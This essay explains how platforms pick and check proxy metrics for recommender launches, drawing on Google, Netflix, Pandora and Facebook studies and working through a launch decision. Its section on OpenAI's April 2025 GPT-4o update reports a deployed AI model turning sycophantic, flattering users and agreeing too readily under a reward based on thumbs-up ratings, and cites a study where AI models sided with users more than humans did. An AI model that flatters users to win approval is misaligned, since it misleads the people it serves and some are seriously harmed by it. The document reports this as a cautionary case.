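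### Google's 60% and Netflix's 95%

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 tests of a large recommendation system, with roughly 1 million to 100 million users each. They started from three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They used three-quarters of the tests to choose the metrics' weights and the rest to evaluate them, rotating until every test had been used for evaluation.

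The proxy score in the table is the number of tests in which the proxy and north star both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, rescaled. The last column uses a formula from the paper to give the share of tests in which the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true effect on the north star. This share is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π if true effects and noise are normally distributed and the average true effect is zero.

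| Metric | Tests in which it moved significantly | Proxy score | Proxy quality | Share of tests in which signs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted average | 18% | 0.67 | 0.302 | 60% |
| Earlier weighted average | 18% | 0.61 | 0.279 | 59% |
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.174 | 56% |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.258 | 58% |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.030 | 51% |

Metric 3 did hardly better than chance, although experts had chosen it and Tripuraneni et al. call it intuitively reasonable. The best weighted average has the right sign in 60% of tests, only about 1.5 percentage points more than metric 2 alone. These figures are averages over all tests, including many in which the north star barely moves. Under the same model, a team that launches only when the proxy rises significantly would do better, with the north star truly improving in about 71% of those launches.

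The 95% agreement mentioned earlier between Netflix's decisions at two weeks and at two months looks much better. That figure comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 1,098 new versions with a control and used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days.

But the two percentages measure different things. Google's 60% refers to the true effect on the north star, which nobody observes. Netflix's 95% comes from comparing two noisy measurements of the same users, and the first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, both measurements will shift in the same direction.

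Netflix also had three possible verdicts: a significant gain, a significant loss and no significant effect. About 79% of the two-month verdicts were "no significant effect", so an analyst who always predicted that verdict would have been right just as often.

The reported figures aren't quite consistent either. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the two-week verdicts showed no significant effect. If that share and the 79% refer to the same comparisons, the verdicts could have matched in at most 92.5% of cases.

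Comparing launch decisions is more useful. Of the versions that would have passed at two weeks, 79% also passed at two months. These made up 65% of all the versions that passed at two months, and none of the two-week passes was significantly worse by then. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company could make up for the missed gains by running about 53% more tests, and that shorter tests free up more than enough capacity to do so. Their argument assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

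For predicting use at two months, then, two weeks of use seems good enough for most decisions.

### Sensitive metrics or aligned ones

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Zito, Greaves and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 tests of a large recommendation system at Google. They measured sensitivity as the share of tests in which a metric moved significantly, and alignment as its correlation with the later effect on daily active users. The more sensitive metrics tended to be less aligned. The short-run value of daily active users was the most aligned metric and the least sensitive. Some of that alignment could be correlated noise, which they acknowledge their measure has difficulty separating from real effects.

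Their method searches for weighted averages that are Pareto optimal, meaning no other weights would improve sensitivity without reducing alignment, or the reverse. It divides the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and finds the most aligned weighted average in each. The team then uses judgement to choose one.

In more than 500 later experiments, the chosen proxy moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-run north star. When the long-run north star moved significantly, the proxy did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-run north star. The proxy and the long-run north star never moved significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, and did so in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

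These results leave out most of the tests in which the proxy moved. The published ratios imply that the long-run north star didn't change significantly in at least 79% of them. Zito and colleagues report that the north star still moved in the right direction on average in such cases, which supports using the proxy for a large set of launches but not for any particular one. The tests they used to build the proxy lasted 30 days, and "long-run" meant only the last week.

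The company also found metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow to use as the launch metric. It added these to its machine-learning systems instead, and several successful launches followed.

Zito and colleagues advise companies to try larger or longer tests before building a proxy. A team can also limit the analysis to users whom the change could have affected. If a new ranker changes the feed of one user in ten, averaging over all users makes the measured effect ten times smaller.

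### Blending a proxy with the north star

Companies can often observe the north star during a test, even if it is noisy. A subscription service knows who has cancelled by the end of the month. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, therefore uses both:

Blend = a × (measured effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (measured effect on the north star)

The team launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero. The weight a is the one that produces the largest expected gain in the north star over many such decisions. For large enough tests, the weights are approximately proportional to:

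(Σ + (1 + z²)·2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ contains the variances and covariances of the true effects across tests, and Γ contains their covariances with the true effect on the north star. Ω describes how much individual users vary, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the significance threshold. The term with n reduces the weight on noisy metrics. It shrinks as the test grows, so larger tests put more weight on the north star.

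Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using plays as the north star metric and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best blend of the two metrics put all the weight on clicks. The weight on plays rose to 48% at 5 million users per group and about 90% at 25 million. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone, although clicks alone did better than plays alone even in the largest tests.

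Clicks worked well as a proxy here because changes that raised clicks also tended to raise plays. Chou repeated the comparison with split tests and found nearly the same relation, so correlated noise doesn't explain it. But a play is also a measure of engagement, and viewers can start a film because of a misleading thumbnail and regret it.

His simulations show that relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier in larger tests, because adding users makes the team more certain that the proxy moved but not that the movement matters. In the baseline settings, where the true effects have a correlation of 0.8, a team that watches only the proxy would launch a change with no effect on the north star 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. A test of the north star itself would wrongly approve the change only 5% of the time at either size.

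A company can also use old tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch, by adding up the north-star effects of the changes each rule would have approved. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this with 123 tests, most of them meant to raise engagement through changes such as better recommendations. Netflix then adopted a new weighted proxy and has computed it for 257 tests. The comparison has to measure those effects with data that wasn't used to apply the rule. Otherwise the same lucky measurements would both get a change approved and make it look successful.

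### Surrogates learned from ordinary use

Few companies have hundreds of suitable tests, so many learn their surrogates from observational data (records of what users did without random assignment), which introduces confounding. Suppose users with plenty of free time click 20 items a day and 90% of them are still active in six months, while busy users click 5 and 60% are still active. A model fitted to these users would estimate that each extra daily click adds 2 percentage points of retention. But a ranker that gets busy users to click one more item a day doesn't give them more free time, so it might not raise retention at all.

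*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%, roughly three times the effect after one month. The effect took 12 to 15 months to stabilize. An autosurrogate, which here means the first-month effect on listening used to predict the long-run effect, would have had the right sign but would have needed to be multiplied by about three.

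Goli and colleagues then tried to estimate the same effects without the random assignment. They controlled for many differences between listeners, followed the same people over time, and used differences in advertisers' demand across cities and age groups. These methods greatly overstated how much advertising reduced listening. They also suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them, which makes sense because subscribers don't hear ads.

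The Pandora comparison is only indirect evidence about surrogate indexes, because it relates advertising to listening rather than early behaviour to later behaviour. But observational surrogates depend on the same kind of adjustment, and a wide range of adjustments failed in that comparison despite unusually rich data.

A biased surrogate can still lead to good decisions. Two organizations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on their observational surrogates mostly matched those based on long-run results. A surrogate that doubles every effect would pass this check, since it preserves each effect's sign and the ranking of changes. But it would mislead a team that had to weigh the gain against a change's drawbacks, because it overstates the gain.

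Estimates based on these surrogates also look more precise than they are. If short-run behaviour explains 4% of the variation in the long-run outcome, the standard error of the predicted effect is a fifth of what it would be if the outcome were measured directly. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for any bias from confounding.

### When the next change is of a different kind

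Surrogates learned from experiments avoid confounding, but they are reliable only if the next test resembles the earlier ones. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on advertisements to predict purchases. If its past ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait ad also gets clicks from people who aren't, so the company would predict too many purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the surrogate would reduce the error, because disappointed visitors leave quickly.

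The same thing can happen within a set of past tests. Suppose 90 tests were of changes that improved relevance, and each 1% gain in clicks came with a 0.2% gain in retention. Another 10 were of changes that made headlines more enticing, and each 1% gain in clicks came with a 0.1% loss in retention. If clicks varied equally in both kinds of test, a surrogate fitted to all 100 would predict a 0.17% gain in retention for every 1% gain in clicks. That prediction would be right on average across these tests but have the wrong sign for every headline change.

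A team therefore needs to know how a change is supposed to work before choosing a surrogate for it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping tests by the mechanism they affect, such as how relevant the items are or how often the app interrupts people. But grouping leaves fewer tests in each group, and estimating the weights of a five-component surrogate from experiments alone requires at least five long tests.

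This is one reason workshop participants preferred simple surrogates. If a weighted average of three metrics rises, a reviewer can see that clicks account for nearly all of the increase and ask whether the change made headlines more enticing. With a model that uses hundreds of inputs, the reviewer may be unable to tell which ones caused the increase.

Surrogates also go out of date as the product and its users change. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five to six months.

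### What a few long holdouts buy

Workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments are very valuable, because they let a company check a surrogate it learned elsewhere. Suppose a company runs five holdouts for a year, each large enough to show clearly whether the north star rose or fell. A surrogate that gets the sign right 60% of the time would have only an 8% chance of predicting all five correctly, while one that is right 85% of the time would have a 44% chance. Five correct predictions can therefore rule out a very poor surrogate but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

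The choice of holdouts also affects the result. Companies usually end tests with very large effects early, so the long ones mostly cover moderate or successful changes. A surrogate could predict the effects of those changes well and still fail on harmful ones. A company with room for only a few long tests should therefore use some of them to test changes to content quality, where known reversals are concentrated.

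A short test also misses many users who rarely visit. Someone with a 1-in-30 chance of opening the app each day has only about a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test, while a daily user is certain to appear. The occasional users may be the ones least likely to stay. A long holdout includes more of them, as well as people who joined after it began.

Zito and colleagues recommend a cumulative holdback, in which one group of users receives none of the changes a company launched based on the same proxy. If the proxy predicted that 40 launches would together raise daily active users by 2%, and the holdback shows a gain of 0.5%, the proxy overstated the total fourfold. Measuring many launches together makes small effects detectable, but it doesn't show which launches fell short, and gains from many launches can mask harm from a few.

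## Which proxy should be chosen, and when should a launch be stopped?

### Seven proxies compared

The table rates seven common proxies. Sensitivity is how easily a test of a week or two can detect a change in the proxy, and delay is how long a team waits for each observation. The ratings are rough because the evidence comes from different platforms.

| Proxy | Alignment with value | Sensitivity | Ease of gaming | Delay |
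|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Weak, because users click before seeing the content | High | Very easy, with a misleading title | Seconds |
| Clicks followed by at least 15 seconds of reading | Better, because quick disappointments don't count | High | Easy, by delaying the disappointment | Under a minute |
| Dwell time | Mixed, because it includes confusion and idle screens | Fairly high, though a few very long visits add noise | Easy, with padding | Minutes |
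| Completion rate | Mixed, with a bias towards short items | High | Easy, with very short or looping clips | Seconds to minutes |
| Likes and shares | Moderate, but a minority of users supply most of them | Medium, because they are rare | Moderate, by asking for them or copying popular posts | Minutes to days |
| Predicted survey answers | Probably the best for single items, but still weak (r of about 0.2 with actual answers) | High, because every view gets a prediction | Hard at first, easier once creators learn what the ranker rewards | None for a prediction, but weeks to collect answers and train the model |
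| Short-run retention | Good for long-run use, uncertain for considered judgement | Low | Hard for a single creator, easy for a team that sends notifications | Days to weeks |

A platform can combine several of these proxies to order items. Actual survey answers are better than any of them for judging a launch, with short-run retention as a second check. Predicted survey answers are more sensitive, but a ranker that optimizes them will raise them whether or not users are happier.

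A company without surveys could use thresholded clicks and "not interested" taps, and have someone read the items the new ranker places at the top. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests another substitute, the list of accounts each user follows. Following an account is more deliberate than clicking, but it isn't independent of the ranker, since people tend to follow accounts the ranker has shown them.

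### Setting the weights

In most companies, employees choose the weights in the ranking score using live tests, surveys and their own judgement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes how Facebook, when it introduced emoji reactions, gave each one five times the weight of a like. Facebook's own research later linked the extra weight on angry reactions to a rise in toxic posts, misinformation and other low-quality content.

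They derive better weights from two properties of each action. Value-faithfulness, F, is how much higher the action's predicted rate is on the better of two items than on the worse one. The noise, s², is the variance of the prediction error. If errors follow bell curves and are independent, the better item ranks first with probability

Φ( Σ wₖFₖ / √(2 Σ wₖ²sₖ²) )

where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The weights that maximize this are proportional to Fₖ/sₖ².

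Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.04, while shares have 0.6 and 0.36. The ratios of faithfulness to error variance are 5 and 1.67, so a click should get three times the weight of a share, even though a share is three times as faithful. With these weights, the better item ranks first 84% of the time, compared with 78% when weighting by faithfulness alone and 76% when using either action alone.

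The team tested the formula on Facebook links from 2017, in a dataset of about 70 million. It used one month's data to set the weights on six reactions, then ranked the next month's links. The formula's weights produced more user value than Facebook's own weights or weights based on faithfulness alone, and also promoted better websites and less misinformation.

The value result is partly circular, because Milli and colleagues defined value by how closely each reaction correlated with the "love" reaction. People can love a post because it flatters their side. The results on misinformation and websites are more convincing, since they rely on fact-checkers and expert ratings.

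In the model, how easily an action can be gamed doesn't affect the best weights for users, because both creators can game it equally easily, so they make the same effort and neither gains. In practice, a clickbait farm loses little by misleading people, while a newspaper may lose subscribers, so rewarding an easily gamed action will favor the farm. It makes sense to give such actions less weight than the formula does.

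Many companies would prefer the weights that maximize retention, but these are hard to find. With ten weights and three possible values for each, there are 59,049 combinations. Even changing one weight at a time would require ten test groups and a control group, or about 43 million users if each group needs the 3.9 million calculated earlier for a small retention effect. The test would take months and wouldn't show how the weights interact. Cunningham and colleagues add that a full ranking score often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Ordinary usage data gives more precise estimates, but confounding makes them biased.

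### Quality terms and limits

A quality term scores an item the same way for every viewer. Facebook, for example, has used raters' scores and the amount of organic traffic a website receives. Such terms can correct for bait that scores well on predicted engagement.

Several platforms also measure how varied an item's audience is. In a 2020 Facebook study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. This signal should be harder to game than likes, because a creator has to please people who usually disagree. But it could penalize good posts for small, like-minded audiences, such as a village choir.

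In a weighted sum, a high enough predicted click rate can outweigh the quality penalty. To avoid this, the team can set a minimum acceptable quality value and have the software maximize engagement without falling below it.

| Post | Predicted click rate | Predicted survey answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2 |
| B | 8% | 4 |
| C | 6% | 3.5 |
| D | 4% | 5 |

Without a limit, the software picks A and B, which get 20 clicks per 100 pages and an average answer of 3. If the average must be at least 3.5, it picks A and D and gets 16 clicks. The bait, A, stays on the page because D's high score offsets its low one. If every post must score at least 3, the software picks B and C, which removes the bait but reduces clicks to 14.

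Software can enforce an average limit across millions of pages by raising the weight on predicted survey answers until the average is high enough. The team then doesn't have to decide how many clicks a survey point is worth, and the weight rises automatically if bait becomes more common. A limit can also protect the worst-affected users. A 2021 paper described a change to YouTube's recommender that reduced "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

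*Learned Ranking Function* (2024) replaces hand-set weights with learned ones. It uses records of users' visits to estimate how much reward follows if someone leaves a page without clicking, and how much more follows if they click each item. It then orders items by expected total reward, so a click on a misleading thumbnail counts for little if it adds little to that total. The method also extends to several objectives with limits, but the team still has to choose the reward. If the team chooses watch time, the system will maximize watch time.

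The prediction model's errors also affect limits on predicted answers, since a post can pass because the model overestimates how much viewers would like it.

### Using a slot to explore

Even with good weights, a ranker can miss value by never showing people items they might love. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that can solve this problem with one of its two slots.

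On each visit, the user picks one of two items or leaves. Leaving is worth 0 on average and a popular item is worth 1. A niche item is worth −1 to most users but (1 − p)/p to the small share p of users who are fans. If 1% of users are fans, it is worth 99 to each fan. These values also vary randomly from item to item.

Engagement here means that the user picks either of the two items shown. An ordinary user does so on 84.5% of visits when both items are popular, and on 75.5% when one of them is niche. If fans of the niche item are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows it, and so never learns which users are fans.

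The alternative policy starts by showing one popular item and one niche item, and keeps showing both as long as the user picks the niche one. Ordinary users pick it 9% of the time, so the experiment lasts about 1.1 visits on average for them. Fans nearly always pick the niche item, so they keep getting it. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items. Utility is the total value users get.

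| How much each visit counts relative to the one before | Engagement | User utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

When later visits count almost as much as the first, utility approaches what the platform could achieve if it knew the fans from the start.

The size of the gain depends on an assumption that the rarer fans are, the more each one values niche items, so the total value of those items to fans stays about the same. If 1% of users are fans and a niche item is worth 10 to each of them, the long-run gain is about 4% instead of 54%. Users who aren't fans lose slightly on the first visit.

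Whether exploring conflicts with engagement also depends on how rare the fans are. If they make up 1% of users, exploring raises total engagement once users make more than about 60 visits, because fans leave less often when they see what they love.

More importantly, the model has no clickbait, because its users always pick what is best for them. Engagement fails in the model only because it can't distinguish mild interest from love. In a real feed, users might click on clickbait in the exploration slot, and the platform would then show them more of it. To judge the experiment, the platform would need survey answers or at least thresholded clicks.

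Besbes and colleagues also simulated a policy that starts without knowing how much users value each type. It explores for a fixed number of visits, then shows whichever type the user picked more often. When a few users had very strong tastes, this policy again raised utility a lot while losing little engagement. Their model leaves out multiple niches, boredom and changing tastes. With 50 niches and one exploration slot per visit, trying each niche once would take 50 visits.

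### When predicted survey answers become the target

As noted earlier, predicted survey answers become less reliable once a ranker optimizes them. Creators may also learn which features earn high predictions.

Fresh surveys of randomly chosen views can detect this. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of viewers will be satisfied with the tenth of views it rates highest, and in surveys at launch 80% say they are. Three months later the model still predicts 80%, but only 75% say they are satisfied. About 500 new answers from that top tenth give an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. The model must not have been trained on those answers, or its predictions will look more accurate than they are.

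Retraining on recent answers can close this gap, but it won't help if the answers themselves stop reflecting value to viewers. For example, if creators end each video by asking for five stars, the predicted and actual answers could both rise while viewers are no better off. The separate question suggested earlier, which no ranker is trained on, could reveal this because its answers would not rise. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends external surveys of regret as a further check, which also prevents the company from choosing the wording.

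Satisfaction can fall for reasons unrelated to the ranker, such as a month of grim news. A platform should therefore keep a small group of users on the old ranker and ask them the same questions as users on the new one.

### A launch decision, step by step

Suppose a new ranker raises watch time by 4% in a live test. Survey value is 0.02 standard deviations lower, based on 6,270 answers from each group. The standard error is √(2/6,270), or about 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.055 to +0.015. Before the test, the team decided to tolerate a loss of up to 0.03.

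An ordinary significance test finds no significant drop, but that doesn't show the change is safe to launch. With only 500 answers per group, even a drop of 0.1 wouldn't be significant, so if this test decided launches, a team could get harmful changes approved by running smaller surveys. A better rule compares the confidence interval for the drop with the largest loss the team will accept.

- If the whole interval is above −0.03, the change passes on survey value.
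- If the whole interval is below −0.03, the team stops the launch.
- If the interval includes −0.03, the test hasn't settled the question.

Here the interval includes −0.03, so the change hasn't been shown to be safe. With no other information, the team could estimate about an 87% chance that value fell and about a 29% chance that it fell by more than 0.03. The team has four main options.

| Option | Cost |
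|---|---|
| Collect more answers | About 17,400 per group if the true change is zero, or 157,000 if it is −0.02 |
| Weaken the change and test it again | Part of the watch-time gain, and the time for another test |
| Launch with a holdout and a rollback rule | Users bear any loss in the meantime, and some effects outlast a rollback |
| Drop the change | The whole 4% gain in watch time |

The sample sizes give an 80% chance that the change passes. If survey answers arrive at Kuaishou's rate of less than one per 10,000 views, collecting 157,000 answers for each group would take more than 1.5 billion views per group. The team could survey more often during the test, but that would annoy people.

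A team shouldn't check the results every day and stop as soon as they look good. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, and each extra check gives a harmful change another chance to pass.

If the two rankers differ by c = 0.25, about 19,600 answers from old logs would be as informative as the 157,000 per group. The limits of reweighting described earlier still apply.

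Delaying a launch also costs money. If revenue rises in proportion to watch time, a platform that earns $1 billion a year forgoes about $770,000 for each week of delay. That gives the team a strong incentive to raise the loss it will tolerate after seeing the result, so it should set the limit in advance.

The team should probably check the logs first. If the logs don't resolve the question, the team should weaken the change, for example by halving the extra weight on watch time. For a small change, this would roughly halve both effects, to a gain of 2% and a loss of 0.01. If the true loss is 0.01, about 39,200 answers per group, a quarter as many as before, would give an 80% chance of passing.

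A holdout launch makes more sense if the team can fully reverse the change. In the X experiment, people who had found accounts through the algorithm kept following them after it was turned off, so a rollback may not restore the old feeds.

A tolerance of 0.03 is also less strict than it may seem. Twitter's entire ranked timeline raised people's desire to see its tweets by only 0.06, although that audit used somewhat different units. If 20 launches in a year each caused a loss of 0.02, the total loss would be 0.4 standard deviations. A company should therefore also set a limit on the total loss for the year and use a cumulative holdback to check it.

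### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT isn't a feed, but OpenAI had faced the same decision as the team above, which was whether to launch something with good metrics despite a vague worry about it.

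OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several weighted reward signals and adjusting the model to produce higher-scoring responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

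The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed its metrics over the testers' unease and launched the update.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

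OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Journalists have since described a more deliberate choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary of the same New York Times investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone raised concerns but was overruled when live tests showed that users kept coming back.

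OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on press reports, says an internal team did warn about it. Both accounts say favourable user data outweighed the staff's concerns.

More survey answers might not have helped. A thumbs-up is already closer to a survey answer than to a click, because it records an opinion, and people like flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a study published in *Science*, in which 11 AI models sided with people over personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. A blind panel would probably have preferred the April update for the same reason. OpenAI needed a separate test for sycophancy, with a limit that applied however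 much users liked the update.

It has since said that it will add such tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when live tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It plans to give spot checks more weight and let volunteers try some models before release. These changes make it easier to stop a launch, but someone still has to decide when a tester's unease is serious enough to do so. A practical rule would be to delay the launch until the team has turned the complaint into a test, which might take a few days for sycophancy.

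OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, but restored access for paying subscribers after strong protests from users. It withdrew the model in February 2026, when it faced 13 lawsuits from users who had suffered breakdowns or other serious harm, or from their families. These cases concern GPT-4o in general, so they provide little evidence about the April update alone. But many people were strongly attached to a model that others blame for serious harm, and return rates would count both groups as successes.

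### The case for launching on engagement

Many product teams would consider these checks too slow. A large platform runs thousands of tests a year, and teams can decide many of them within a week from clicks. Survey answers take longer to collect, and users go without good changes while teams wait for them.

Engagement also funds the service and has usually helped retain users. When platforms turned off ranking for some users, those users visited less for months or years. Most early gains also last. If higher engagement usually means more value to users, a company that launches quickly and fixes occasional mistakes may serve them better than one that tests everything for months.

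This is a good argument for changes that don't affect what people see, such as faster loading. It is weaker for changes to the ranker, because the known reversals mostly involve changes to content quality. The company also has to notice mistakes before it can fix them later, and it can't tell from a rise in visits whether people regret what they watched.

Careful ranking needn't drive users away, either. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that many quality terms significantly increase long-term retention. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey-prediction models correlated with long-term retention, though not every survey did, and there was no clear public evidence.

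A company can also reserve its surveys for changes that have already passed an engagement test and that substantially alter what people see. It could start with changes that remove a quality term or give more weight to an easily gamed action. If it collects 3,000 answers a day, it has enough in a year for about 87 tests with 6,270 answers per group.
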